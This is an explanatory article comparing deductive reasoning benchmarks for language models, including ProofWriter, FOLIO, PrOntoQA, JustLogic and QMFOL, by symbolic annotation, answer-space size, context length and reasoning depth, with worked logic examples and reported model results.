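# Deductive reasoning benchmarks for language models compared by symbolic annotation, answer-space size and context length

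## What a deductive reasoning benchmark contains

A deductive reasoning benchmark is a set of problems that test whether a language model can work out what follows from given statements. Each problem has a correct answer, and the model's score is usually the share of problems it gets right. Some researchers write programs that generate thousands of problems, others take problems from admission tests and civil-service exams, and *TurnaboutLLM* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2025) adapts them from detective video games. The same score, such as 60%, may be impressive on one benchmark but not far above guessing on another.

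### Deduction and entailment

Deduction is reasoning in which the conclusion must be true if all the premises are true. The premises are the statements given as true in the problem, and they entail a conclusion when they guarantee its truth in this way. A counterexample is a situation in which the premises hold and the conclusion does not, and one is enough to show that an entailment fails. On the model-based account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, an argument is valid when it has no counterexamples.

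Take three premises:

> Every archivist has a key. No visitor has a key. Mara is an archivist.

The premises entail that Mara has a key, whether or not any real archive works like this. In *Towards LogiGLUE*, Luo, Kumbhar and colleagues (2023) distinguish validity, where the premises fully support the conclusion, from soundness, where the premises are also true. They note that machine-generated problems often have valid conclusions that rest on rules that are false in the real world.

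Judging how evidence bears on a claim is a different skill from deduction. If a neighbour saw Tom inside the locked archive at midnight, that strengthens the claim that Tom has a key but doesn't entail it, because someone may have let him in. Graduate admission tests mix the two skills, and the question types that Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) list in *ReClor* include both "implication" and "strengthen". The word "inference" doesn't always mean deduction in this field either. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) point out in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* that natural language inference, an older task of judging how two pieces of text relate, accepts whatever "a person would typically infer", and many people would infer that Tom has a key.

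### The example in first-order logic

First-order logic is a formal language for talking about objects, their properties and the relations between them. It has symbols for "every" (∀), "some" (∃), "if … then" (→), "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨). The archivist premises become:

- ∀x (Archivist(x) → HasKey(x))
- ∀x (Visitor(x) → ¬HasKey(x))
- Archivist(mara)

The visitor rule means that if something is a visitor, it does not have a key. The derivation takes two steps.

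1. Put Mara in place of x in the archivist rule: if Mara is an archivist, she has a key. She is an archivist, so HasKey(mara).
2. Put Mara in place of x in the visitor rule: if Mara is a visitor, she does not have a key. But she has one, so ¬Visitor(mara).

A solver is a program that decides what follows from formulas, or which assignments satisfy them. On a problem this small, anyone can do the same by hand by checking every combination. Mara may or may not be an archivist, have a key, or be a visitor, which gives eight combinations. Seven violate a premise, and in the remaining one she is an archivist, has a key and is not a visitor. That answers every question about her that can be expressed with these three properties.

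### Unknown or false: the case of Tom

Now ask whether Tom has a key. The premises do not mention him, and four of his eight combinations survive:

- an archivist with a key
- a key holder who is neither archivist nor visitor
- a visitor without a key
- someone with no key and neither role

Tom has a key in two of these and lacks one in the other two. Neither "Tom has a key" nor its denial follows.

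The answer a benchmark should count as right here depends on a convention that Reiter (1977) set out for question-answering systems in *On Closed World Data Bases*. Under the open-world assumption, which is ordinary practice in logic, a claim with no proof either way is unknown. Under the closed-world assumption, a simple positive fact that can't be proved is treated as false, so "Tom has a key" is false. The closed-world assumption suits records that are supposed to be complete. UT Austin's *Closed World Assumption* gives the example of a company database. If it contains no employee over eighty, the company probably has none. The assumption suits stories less well because they leave most things out.

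The choice also changes how much reasoning an item requires. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) includes both versions of its problems. The closed-world version omits rules with negative conclusions, such as "No visitor has a key", as redundant. "Mara is a visitor" is then false because nothing proves it, and a solver doesn't need to use the fact that she has a key.

Their open-world version counts a fact as established only if the text states it or applying a rule produces it. The visitor rule, written as "if someone is a visitor then they do not have a key", produces conclusions only about keys, so "Mara is a visitor" is labeled unknown, while full first-order logic makes it false. Anyone comparing labels across benchmarks therefore needs to know which inference steps each one allows, as well as whether its world is open or closed.

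### The parts of an item

An item is one problem in a benchmark. It has a text, a question, a set of possible answers and a correct answer, and sometimes a record of the reasoning. These parts have different names in different papers. Clark and colleagues describe an item as a context, a statement and an answer, while Tafjord and colleagues call the text a theory. Each exam question collected in *LogiQA* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) has a paragraph, a question and four candidate answers.

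Items can differ in symbolic annotation, answer space and context length, which have little to do with the logic itself. Yuan and colleagues include all three in a table comparing deductive benchmarks. Each can change in the archivist problem while the premises stay the same.

**Symbolic annotation** is a record of the problem's logical structure, supplied with the text. For the archivist item, it could be the three formulas, the two-step proof, or a tree with the premises as leaves and "Mara is not a visitor" at the root. An exam question normally comes with only the letter of the right option. The model being tested need not see the annotation, which is mainly for the people running the test. They can use it to confirm the correct answer with a solver, count the steps a problem needs, or check a model's intermediate conclusions against the proof.

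Writing the formulas takes judgement. "Every archivist has a key" might mean that each has their own or that they all share one, and HasKey(x) does not distinguish the two readings. Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues (2022) paired human-written sentences with formulas in *FOLIO*. They found that a sentence can have several translations that are not equivalent, and they wrote a protocol to keep their annotators consistent. Yuan and colleagues' table marks annotation with only a tick or a cross, which hides some intermediate cases. It gives *ZebraLogic* a cross, although Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) internally translate every clue of its puzzles into a formula.

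**Answer space** is the set of distinct answers a model could give to one item under the task's rules. It fixes the chance score, which is the accuracy to expect from guessing uniformly over that set. Here are three ways of posing the archivist problem, under the open-world assumption and with full first-order logic:

| Form | Task | Correct answer | Possible answers | Chance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
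| Claim | "Mara is a visitor." True, false or unknown? | False | 3 | 33.3% |
| Four options | Which of these follows? A. Tom has a key. B. Everyone with a key is an archivist. C. Mara is not a visitor. D. Some visitor has a key. | C | 4 | 25% |
| List | State everything that follows about Mara: is she an archivist, a key holder, a visitor? | Archivist, has a key, not a visitor | 27 | 3.7% |

There are 27 possible answers because an answer can assert, deny or leave out each of the three properties (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). The list must be limited to a fixed set of simple facts. Otherwise it would never end, since statements such as "Mara has a key or it is raining" also follow. Tafjord and colleagues call this kind of task enumeration, and one of their measures is an exact-match score, which gives credit only when every part of an answer is right. A model that lists Mara's job and her key but omits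 that she is not a visitor scores zero. Answer spaces can be much larger. In ZebraLogic the answer is a completely filled grid, and in TurnaboutLLM it is a pair consisting of one piece of testimony and one piece of evidence that contradicts it.

A larger answer space makes lucky guesses rarer but does not by itself make the deduction harder, since all three forms use the same two steps. With four options, though, a model can also reach C by eliminating A, B and D.

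The size of a dataset's answer space is worth checking in the dataset's own paper. FOLIO, for example, has three labels, so its chance score is 33%, but *Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey by Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), lists it as a two-way classification, which would imply 50%.

**Context length** is the amount of text that comes with the question, in words or in tokens, the word pieces that a model reads. The three archivist premises run to 14 words. Here they are again in 89:

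> The county record office opened late on Tuesday because the boiler had failed again, and the caretaker would let nobody in until the engineer had gone. Mara, an archivist, waited on the steps beside a man named Tom, who told her about his grandfather's pigeons. Every archivist has a key and no visitor has one, but a key was no use while the caretaker was keeping everyone out. At ten the doors opened. Someone had left a window ajar in the reading room, and the clock there was eleven minutes slow.

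The answers in the table stay the same. The formulas and proof from the short version also still apply, so a benchmark builder could include them with the story or leave them out.

The story also introduces new sources of error. Most readers will picture Tom as a visitor and conclude that he has no key, but he might be a new archivist, so "Tom has a key" is still unknown. Small changes of wording can also change the answer. If the story said that the office *gives* every archivist a key on their first day, it would no longer entail that Mara has a key, because she could have lost hers since.

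### Text length, number of premises and reasoning depth

Reasoning depth is the number of inference steps in the longest chain from premises to conclusion. "Mara is an archivist" has depth 0 because the text states it. "Mara has a key" has depth 1, and "Mara is not a visitor" has depth 2. When a conclusion has several proofs, Clark and colleagues use the depth of the shallowest one.

Depth, text length and the number of premises can each change without the others, though people often treat them as one thing called difficulty. The boiler and the pigeons made the text about six times longer without changing the proof. Adding twenty premises such as "Jonas is an archivist" and "Every archivist has a desk" wouldn't change Mara's proof either. Depth can grow with little extra text. If we add "Everyone with a key signs the log" and "Everyone who signs the log has had fire training", it takes three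 steps to conclude that Mara has had fire training. A proof can also be wide and shallow. If anyone who is employed, insured, trained and over eighteen has a key, proving that Mara has one takes five premises (the rule and four facts about her) but only one step.

Papers define reasoning depth in different ways, so a depth-5 result from one benchmark may not be comparable with one from another. Schoelkopf and colleagues present a chart as the distribution of reasoning depths in FOLIO and also describe it as the number of premises needed to reach a conclusion. By that count, "Mara is not a visitor" has depth 3. Unprovable claims have no proof to measure, so Clark and colleagues assign them a depth based on where the search for a proof fails, whereas Tafjord and colleagues put most of theirs in a separate "N/A" row.

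In generated problems, the quantities also tend to rise together. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) introduces PROLONG, a benchmark in which the proof uses every rule and fact in the text. Its depth and context length had a correlation of 0.97. If accuracy falls as such problems get deeper, the accuracy curve alone cannot show whether the extra steps or the longer text caused the drop.

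### Right answers for wrong reasons

A model can answer "false" to "Mara is a visitor" without using the key rules. It may have learned from ordinary text that archivists are staff and visitors are not. It may also default to "false" when unsure, or simply guess, which is correct a third of the time.

PROLONG offers some direct evidence that this happens. Its problems ask whether a set of rules and facts proves a given statement, and the builders made the unprovable cases by altering one necessary fact. At the greatest depth, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 correctly called 84 statements unprovable. Al-Negheimish and colleagues examined the reasoning summaries for those answers and found that only 34 identified the missing fact. Another 21 attributed the gap to facts that the text did support, 15 were vague, and 14 gave an answer with no reasoning. These proportions are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI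 releases only a summary of the model's reasoning and a language model did most of the marking. Still, missing detail does not easily explain the 21 summaries that identified the wrong fact, and accuracy alone would have counted all 84 answers as equally good.

### The main datasets in order of date

Four of the main datasets date from 2020. RuleTaker contains rule problems generated by Clark and colleagues, and ProofWriter built on them. ReClor and LogiQA are collections of exam questions. FOLIO followed in 2022, and ZebraLogic, TurnaboutLLM and CogniLoad appeared in 2025. CogniLoad is a synthetic benchmark with separate settings for text length, intrinsic difficulty and the density of distracting material. PROLONG dates from October 2026.

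## Benchmarks generated from formal rules, such as ProofWriter

In a generated benchmark, a program produces formulas, works out what follows from them, and then turns them into sentences. Each item therefore comes with its logical structure, and no one has to write formulas for an existing English text. ProofWriter uses a procedure of this kind that Clark and colleagues designed for RuleTaker.

### How the program makes an item

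RuleTaker has two kinds of fact. An attribute fact gives something a property, as in is(Alan, Big), and a relation fact links two things, as in eats(Dog, Rabbit). A rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion, such as is(X, Young) ∧ is(X, Round) → is(X, Kind). The program then works through five steps.

1. **Sample a theory.** It draws 1 to 16 facts and 1 to 9 rules at random. Theories that use only attributes have four people and seven attributes, taken from pools of 10 names and 14 attributes.
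2. **Compute what follows.** It applies the rules to the facts, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. This must end, because there are only so many people and attributes. The program notes how it reached each conclusion.
3. **Discard unsuitable theories.** It drops theories that contradict themselves, theories in which a property depends on its own absence ("if someone is not kind then they are kind"), and theories whose proofs are too shallow for the dataset.
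4. **Choose the statements.** At each depth it takes one conclusion as a true statement and negates another to get a false one. It adds an equal number of statements based on facts it could not prove. Half of these stay as they are and count as false, and the program negates the other half to make them true.
5. **Write the English.** It fits each rule into one of three sentence patterns, such as "All rough people are green".

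A theory with proofs up to depth 5 yields up to 24 statements, half of them true. The balancing in step 4 also makes "not" appear about as often in true statements as in false ones, so the word alone doesn't predict the answer.

Because the program records depth, researchers can train a model on shallow items and test it on deeper ones. Clark and colleagues did this with RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. When trained only on statements it could look up in the text, the model got 11.2% of depth-5 items right. This is far worse than guessing, presumably because the model had learned to label as false anything the text doesn't state. Training on items up to depth 2 raised the figure to 37.2%, and training up to depth 3 raised it to 97.6%.

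Bugs in a generator can still produce bad labels. Tafjord and colleagues found that a fault in RuleTaker's checks had let through a few theories with more than one valid set of answers. Some rules also had no clear scope, such as "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy", which depends on who else exists. The researchers regenerated the theories for ProofWriter to remove both problems.

### The proof that Charlie is quiet

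The ProofWriter paper opens with an example that has four facts and four rules. The facts are that Charlie is blue, Charlie is big, Erin is young and Dave is white. The rules, with letters added here, are:

- **A.** If someone is blue then they are kind.
- **B.** Kind people are young.
- **C.** If someone is big and young then they are quiet.
- **D.** If someone is young and not kind then they are big.

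The statement to test is "Charlie is quiet". It is true, and the proof has three steps.

| Step | What is known | Rule | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Charlie is blue | A | Charlie is kind |
| 2 | Charlie is kind | B | Charlie is young |
| 3 | Charlie is big, Charlie is young | C | Charlie is quiet |

The text states that Charlie is blue and that he is big. The other entries are intermediate conclusions that the proof must establish. The proof does not involve Erin, Dave or rule D.

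The closed-world and open-world versions of ProofWriter give different answers to whether Erin is quiet. In the closed-world version, nothing proves that Erin is kind, so she counts as not kind. Rule D then makes her big, and rule C makes her quiet, so the answer is true. In the open-world version, whether she is kind is unknown, so rule D doesn't apply and the answer is unknown. The closed-world assumption can therefore make new claims true as well as making unproven claims false, because treating a claim as false can satisfy a rule's condition.

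Each version comes as five datasets of about 100,000 questions, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. The depth-5 set also includes questions at depth 4. Tafjord and colleagues divided the answers equally among the labels, so the chance score is 50% in the closed-world version, which has two labels, and 33.3% in the open-world version, which has three. They supply all possible proofs of every conclusion that follows from each theory. These conclusions can be up to 10 steps deep, although the questions only go up to depth 5.

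### What proofs add to the answers

In *PRover*, Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) trained a model to give a proof along with its answer. The model selects the facts and rules that belong in the proof and then predicts how they connect. Charlie's proof in this format has five nodes (two facts and three rules) and four arrows between them.

Their scoring credits a proof only if the answer is correct and the nodes and arrows exactly match a recorded proof. A model that leaves out "Charlie is big" or adds the unnecessary fact that Erin is young gets no credit for its proof.

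Tafjord and colleagues used the same scoring to compare PRover with their own model, also called ProofWriter, which writes proofs as text. One variant writes the whole proof at once. Another derives a single conclusion, adds it to the text, and repeats. The table gives results on depth-5 questions for models all trained on the same kind of data.

| Model | Deepest proofs in training | Version of the data | Right answers | Right proofs |
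|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRover | 5 | Original RuleTaker | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| ProofWriter, whole proof at once | 5 | Original RuleTaker | 99.3% | 86.4% |
| ProofWriter, whole proof at once | 3 | Open-world | 93.7% | 35.1% |
| ProofWriter, one step at a time | 3 | Open-world | 98.8% | 86.4% |

PRover and ProofWriter have indistinguishable answer accuracy on the original data, but their proof accuracy differs by 21 points. The gap in proof accuracy is wider between the two ProofWriter variants trained only to depth 3. Both answer more than 93% of the questions correctly, but the variant that writes everything at once usually gets the proof wrong.

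Some of the decline with depth comes from exact-match scoring, which can give a model a low score on long proofs even when its single steps are fairly reliable. PRover got 93.1% of depth-1 proofs right. If it handled every step that well and its errors were independent, it would complete five steps in a row about 70% of the time, which is not far above the 65.1% it achieved.

A wrong proof also doesn't show that the answer was a guess. PRover has separate components for answering and for building the proof, so one can fail while the other works. ProofWriter's whole-proof variant gives its answer before the proof, and the proof isn't guaranteed to reflect how it reached that answer. The step-by-step variant avoids this problem because it answers by looking for the statement among the conclusions it has already drawn, and its proof is a record of those steps. For other models, proof annotation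 tests whether they can produce a valid justification, not how they reason. That is still worth testing, given PROLONG's correct verdicts with wrong explanations.

### Questions with thousands of proofs

Suppose Charlie's theory also had the rule "Big people are kind". There would then be two ways to show that he is kind, from his being blue or from his being big, and so two proofs that he is quiet. If a conclusion depended on five intermediate conclusions with five derivations each, it would have 5⁵ = 3,125 proofs. Tafjord and colleagues report that some of their depth-5 questions have more than 3,000.

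Checking against a single reference proof is unfair when a question has several valid proofs. If the reference used "Charlie is blue", a scorer would reject the equally valid proof that uses "Charlie is big". Saha and colleagues avoid this by accepting a match with any recorded proof. Their follow-up, *multiPRover* (2021), generates several proofs for each question and measures how many of the recorded proofs it recovers. Both methods need a complete list of proofs, which ProofWriter can supply only because its theories are small.

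The alternative is to check the steps, as *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does for 900 problems that have between 2 and 19 derivations each. A derivation here is a minimal set of premises that proves the conclusion. In one example, Emma can enter a vault with a PIN, a fingerprint or a security escort, and the model has to find every route. Wu and colleagues build each problem backwards from its conclusion and give new premises new symbols so that no unplanned derivation appears.

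To score an answer, a language model separates the proofs in it and translates each step into a formula. The theorem prover Prover9 then checks that every step follows from the premises it cites and that the premises used are enough for the conclusion. This method needs no reference proof, and its verdicts matched those of human experts on 95.2% of proofs. The best language-model judge matched them on 83.9%, even with a reference proof. Prover9 can check only the formulas it receives, so a verdict can still be wrong if the language model mistranslates a step.

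Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, finding at least one valid proof for 96.1% of the problems. A benchmark that required only one proof would therefore have made the task look nearly solved. But the prompt asked for as many derivations as possible, and the model found only 59.6% of them overall and 48.5% on problems with eight or more. Finding at least one was slightly easier on problems with more derivations, but finding them all was much harder.

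Wu and colleagues' comparison table gives ProofWriter one derivation per problem, which seems inconsistent with the thousands that Tafjord and colleagues recorded. In LogicGraph, two proofs that use the same premises in a different arrangement count as one derivation. This explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

### Other tasks from the same theories

ProofWriter uses the same theories for two tasks besides judging a single statement, each with its own answer space. These tasks are possible because everything that follows from each theory is known.

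**Listing all conclusions.** This is the enumeration task from the archivist example, applied to a whole theory. A theory with four people, seven attributes and eight stated facts has 28 possible attribute facts, 20 of which are not stated. Any subset of those 20 could be the answer, so there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible lists, compared with two possible answers to the true-or-false question.

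Scores for listing a theory's conclusions can depend heavily on whether partly correct lists earn credit. F1 gives partial credit by combining the share of listed conclusions that are right with the share of right conclusions that the model listed. Tafjord and colleagues trained the model that generates the whole list at once on theories up to depth 3 and tested it on depth-5 theories in the closed-world version. Its F1 score was 94.5%, but only 44.6% of its lists were exactly right. The step-by-step model reached 99.5% F1 and got 93.9% of its lists exactly right. A typical depth-5 theory has about ten conclusions, and an exact match requires all of them.

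**Finding a missing fact.** The model receives a statement that doesn't follow from the given facts and rules, and must name every fact that would, on its own, make it provable. In the open-world version of the Charlie example, "Erin is quiet" is unknown, and adding "Erin is big" would make it provable. The correct answers come from a program that adds each possible fact in turn and uses a theorem prover to check whether the statement now follows.

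The model got the complete set right for 93.5% of the depth-5 questions. It found 98.7% of the facts that completed a one-step proof, but 78.1% of those that completed a five-step proof.

In one published example, the task is to find facts that would prove that Dave is rough. The paper lists two answers, that he is young and that he is smart. But under the printed rules, white people are smart and smart people are rough, so "Dave is white" would work too. The omission may be only in the printed example, but if the data has such a gap, a model that found all three facts would lose the point under this scoring.

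### A vocabulary of 101 words

The main weakness of ProofWriter is its limited vocabulary and range of sentence patterns. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains 101 different words, compared with 4,351 in FOLIO. Its text scores below American first-grade level on a standard readability formula. A model can therefore learn how each sentence pattern maps onto a rule without being able to handle the same rule in ordinary prose.

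Clark and colleagues tested the effect of wording with about 40,000 questions on theories that crowdworkers had reworded. For example, three short facts about Alan became "Alan, who is round and also kind, tends to be rather blue". A model trained only on the templates scored 66% on these questions, while one whose training data included reworded theories scored 98%. The model could therefore learn to handle the logic, and much of the original shortfall came from the wording.

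Random sampling also limits how difficult the logic is, although the rule language can express hard problems. *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* (2021) constructs hard theories by writing 3SAT, a standard family of difficult logic problems, in RuleTaker's sentence forms.

Because ProofWriter's language is artificial, knowledge of the world is little help in answering questions such as whether Gary is red. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the questions without the premises, it scored 37.0%, close to the chance score of 33.3%. Attempts to make the language richer have to preserve this advantage.

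### PrOntoQA over eighteen months

PrOntoQA, which Saparov and He released in 2022, uses templates to generate true-or-false problems on demand and supplies the steps needed to solve each one. Users can choose the number of steps, add irrelevant statements, and use a "false ontology", in which the premises contradict common knowledge. A later extension, PrOntoQA-OOD, fills its templates with invented nouns, as in "Every lempus is a lorpus". False premises and invented nouns both stop a model from relying on memorised facts.

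In *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) tested leading models from December 2023, September 2024 and June 2025 on 300 of these problems and checked whether the models' explanations contained every required step. The problems had false premises and included irrelevant statements, and equal numbers needed one, two and three steps. The table shows results for a plain question and for a prompt that told the model to start from the facts and apply rules until it reached the answer.

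| Model | Date | Right answers, plain question | Share of those with complete reasoning | Right answers, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 83.0% | 1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 93.3% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 73.3% | 59.7% | 98.3% |
| OpenAI o3 | 2025 | 96.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

The paper is inconsistent about which Claude model it tested in 2024, so the table leaves Claude out. The 100% score for o3 is based on 123 completed problems because the computing budget was limited.

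GPT-4 scored 1% on plain questions because it usually replied with just "True" or "False", which left no reasoning to check. With instructions it was already as accurate as GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's ten-point lead on plain questions isn't evidence that it was better at deduction. McGinness and Baumgartner conclude that most of the improvement between 2023 and 2024 came from models working step by step without being told to, while the 2025 models gained from training to reason before answering.

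The same study shows that the templated problems are easy to translate and solve. Phi-4, a small model with 14 billion parameters, saw three worked examples and then translated the problems into a standard format for the solver Z3. The combination got 99.3% right, and Z3 took at most 10 milliseconds to solve each problem, which required one to three steps of logic.

### JustLogic and its shortcut

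Chen and colleagues built JustLogic to provide more varied sentences. It uses propositional logic, in which a letter stands for a whole sentence. Its program picks a conclusion and supports it with one of seven forms of argument, such as "p or q; not p; therefore q". It can support the premises in the same way until the argument is as large as required. It then replaces the letters with sentences from a collection of about a million general statements and adds one of 50 phrasings, such as "Once we know that …, we also know that …".

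The resulting items are odd but readable. In one, the premises are that either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark, and that if either is true, fertilizers contain phosphorus. The conclusion is that fertilizers contain phosphorus. The vocabulary rises to 10,557 words. GPT-4 scores 33.7% without the premises, which is almost exactly chance.

JustLogic has 7,000 items, with 1,000 at each "proof size" from 1 to 7. Proof size is the total number of argument forms in an item, which can exceed the reasoning depth because arguments can branch. Only 21 of the 1,000 items at size 7 contain a chain of seven steps. The released items include their full structure, which Chen and colleagues used to check every label by testing all combinations of true and false. This confirmed 6,972 of the 7,000 labels.

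But the new sentences brought a new shortcut. When the right answer is true or false, the statement in question is the argument's conclusion or its negation, so its content appears somewhere in the paragraph. When the right answer is uncertain, the program takes the statement from elsewhere in the collection, and its content does not appear. A simple rule can exploit this:

- If the statement's content is missing from the paragraph, answer "uncertain".
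- Otherwise, look for a phrase that negates the statement and choose between true and false accordingly.

This method involves no deduction. It scores 71.8% from the text alone and 79.6% with access to the generator's own symbols, which make matching sentences easier. Seven of the ten models that Chen and colleagues tested scored below 79.6%. The human participants averaged 73.0%, although there were only 18 of them, with seven questions each.

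An April 2026 version of GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 88.8%. To see how much the shortcut might contribute, Chen and colleagues rescored the models on the items it gets wrong. GPT-5.5 fell to 83.2%, while DeepSeek R1 fell from 80.9% to 66.2%. The human average rose to 77.8%, which suggests that people weren't using the shortcut. GPT-5.5's result therefore holds up fairly well, but a score of 75% or 80% on JustLogic is weak evidence of deduction unless the score on these items is also reported.

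ProofWriter is less vulnerable to this trick because its unprovable statements reuse the names and attributes in the text. Its small vocabulary helps here, though it is a weakness in other respects.

### QMFOL and the round trip through a prover

A language model can write more natural sentences than a template can, but it may change the logic. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to catch such changes by translating the text back into formulas.

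The program first builds a problem in a restricted first-order logic that has properties but no relations between things. It controls depth and width separately, where width is the number of extra conditions and alternatives in the rules. It can also add distractor rules, which share properties with the real ones but don't affect the answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 then gives each property a meaning that fits a given topic. For the topic "university", a property might become "has passed the comprehensive exam". The same model writes the sentences and later translates them back into formulas. The program keeps the item if the theorem prover Vampire gets the original label from the new formulas. Otherwise the model tries again, and the program drops the item after too many failures.

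This check covers only the label, so it can miss a mistranslated premise that the proof doesn't need. It can also miss errors because the same model translates in both directions and can make an error in one direction and reverse it in the other. Zheng and colleagues inspected 50 items by hand and found no inconsistencies, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

The resulting benchmark, QMFOLBench, has 2,880 items with depths and widths from 5 to 20, well beyond those of ProofWriter's questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 99.0% right, and GPT-5.4 got 97.4% at its high reasoning setting. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 scored 60.3%. Most of that loss came from false conclusions, 87.7% of which it labeled unknown. To recognize a conclusion as false, a model must find a contradiction, which it will miss if it stops early.

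Distractors hurt weaker models far more than strong ones. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 76.7% with no distractors to 50.4% with twenty, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped by less than one percentage point. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the distractors with a similar amount of irrelevant filler, Qwen3-32B scored 75.7%, so its decline came almost entirely from the related rules rather than the extra text.

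Realistic topics also reintroduced world knowledge. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scored 96.7% on university items but 77.9% on mathematics items. One mathematics item includes the premise that every natural number is a multiple of 2 and has the conclusion that no natural number is a Mersenne number. The model answered "true" on the grounds that Mersenne numbers, which have the form 2ⁿ − 1, are odd and so could not exist if all numbers were even. The recorded label is "unknown", and Zheng and colleagues count the answer as an intrusion of outside knowledge.

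However, the model's argument is valid on the usual definition of a Mersenne number. The label is right only if "Mersenne number" is an arbitrary name for some property. The prover could not have detected the problem, because the term is only an arbitrary name in the formulas.

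## Benchmarks that pair human-written sentences with formulas, such as FOLIO

People wrote both the sentences and the formulas in FOLIO. Its text is much closer to ordinary prose than ProofWriter's, and a solver can still derive the answer to each item from the formulas. However, whether a formula matches its sentence depends on the accuracy of the person who wrote it, and many of FOLIO's formulas are wrong.

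### Two ways to write a story

For FOLIO, Schoelkopf and colleagues recruited computer science students and researchers who had studied first-order logic. These annotators produced 487 stories in 980 hours. A story is a set of premises with about three conclusions, each labeled true, false or unknown. There are 1,430 conclusions in all, although one table in the paper gives 1,435. The average story has five premises of about ten words each, so the context before a conclusion is only about 50 words long.

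Most of FOLIO's stories (304) are in a subset called WikiLogic. For these, annotators browsed random Wikipedia pages to find a topic, then wrote the premises and conclusions from scratch.

The other 183 stories, called HybLogic, started from templates built out of syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises, such as "All M are P; all S are M; so all S are P". Only 24 of the 256 possible forms are valid. The researchers chained valid forms so that the conclusion of one became a premise of the next, and added "and", "or" and "if". Annotators then replaced the letters with everyday phrases. Most HybLogic conclusions need five to eight premises, while most WikiLogic conclusions need one to five.

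Reviewers found factual errors or bias in 39.2% of the stories and rewrote them. They also set rules for ambiguous words. "Either … or" always means exactly one of the two, but a plain "or" can include both, and the reader often has to judge which is meant.

Some stories relied on common sense that a solver lacks. A person who reads that an archive is in Leeds and that Leeds is in England will conclude that the archive is in England. A solver can't do this without the premise that if one thing is in a second and the second is in a third, then the first is in the third. Reviewers added such premises to both the text and the formulas.

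Finally, the researchers checked the labels by running the formulas through an inference engine from a Stanford University course. The engine returns true, false or unknown for each conclusion.

FOLIO includes formulas but no proofs. P-FOLIO, a 2024 extension by Han and colleagues, adds human-written reasoning chains. TurnaboutLLM has hand-written inference trees.

### The wild-turkey story

One WikiLogic story is about a turkey called Tom. Here it is with slightly shortened names in the formulas:

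| | Premise | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every wild turkey is an Eastern, Osceola, Gould's, Merriam's, Rio Grande or Ocellated turkey. | ∀x (WildTurkey(x) → Eastern(x) ∨ Osceola(x) ∨ Goulds(x) ∨ Merriams(x) ∨ RioGrande(x) ∨ Ocellated(x)) |
| 2 | Tom is not an Eastern. | ¬Eastern(tom) |
| 3 | Tom is not an Osceola. | ¬Osceola(tom) |
| 4 | Tom is not a Gould's. | ¬Goulds(tom) |
| 5 | Tom is neither a Merriam's nor a Rio Grande. | ¬Merriams(tom) ∧ ¬RioGrande(tom) |
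| 6 | Tom is a wild turkey. | WildTurkey(tom) |

The story has three conclusions:

- **Tom is an Ocellated wild turkey: true.** Put Tom in place of x in premise 1. He is a wild turkey, so he belongs to one of the six types. Premises 2 to 5 rule out five of them.
- **Tom is an Eastern wild turkey: false.** Premise 2 denies it outright.
- **Joey is a wild turkey: unknown.** No premise mentions Joey. He could be a wild turkey of any type, or not a turkey at all.

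The story has six premises, and only the first conclusion needs all of them. The second takes a single lookup, so conclusions from the same story can differ a lot in difficulty, though each counts equally in the score. In the paper's caption, the number of premises is wrongly given as five, and all of them are described as necessary for the conclusions.

### What the inference engine can and cannot check

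The engine checks whether the label follows from the formulas, which is useful because people make mistakes even in short arguments. The sample HybLogic template in the paper seems to contain one. Its premises are that all M are P, all S are M, everything is either S or A, all A are B, all D are B, no C is B, and *a* is either C or P. Its conclusion, which the paper labels true, is that if *a* is C or D (but not both), it can't be exactly one of A and B. But if *a* is D, B, S, M and P, and is neither A nor C, every premise holds and the conclusion fails, so the label should be unknown, an error that an engine would catch.

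What the engine can't check is whether the formulas mean what the sentences mean, since it never sees the English. Suppose an annotator left the condition out of the first turkey premise and wrote:

> ∀x (Eastern(x) ∨ Osceola(x) ∨ Goulds(x) ∨ Merriams(x) ∨ RioGrande(x) ∨ Ocellated(x))

This means that everything is one of the six types of turkey. All three labels would stay the same. Tom is still an Ocellated by elimination, and premise 2 still rules out Eastern. Joey must now be one of the six types, but the formulas don't imply that the six types are wild turkeys, so "Joey is a wild turkey" remains unknown. The mistake would affect a label only if a conclusion stated whether Joey belongs to one of the types.

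FOLIO contains mistakes of this sort. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025) found that it translates "Some musicians love music" as ∃x (Musician(x) → Love(x, music)). An "if … then" statement is true whenever its condition is false, so this formula is true as long as something exists that isn't a musician. The formula should use "and" (∧) instead of the arrow.

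### GPT-4 and human readers in the original tests

GPT-4 scored 64.2% on FOLIO's 226 test items after seeing eight worked examples. Always answering "true" would have scored 38.5%. Computer science students familiar with first-order logic scored 95.98%, and high school and community college students scored 61.82%.

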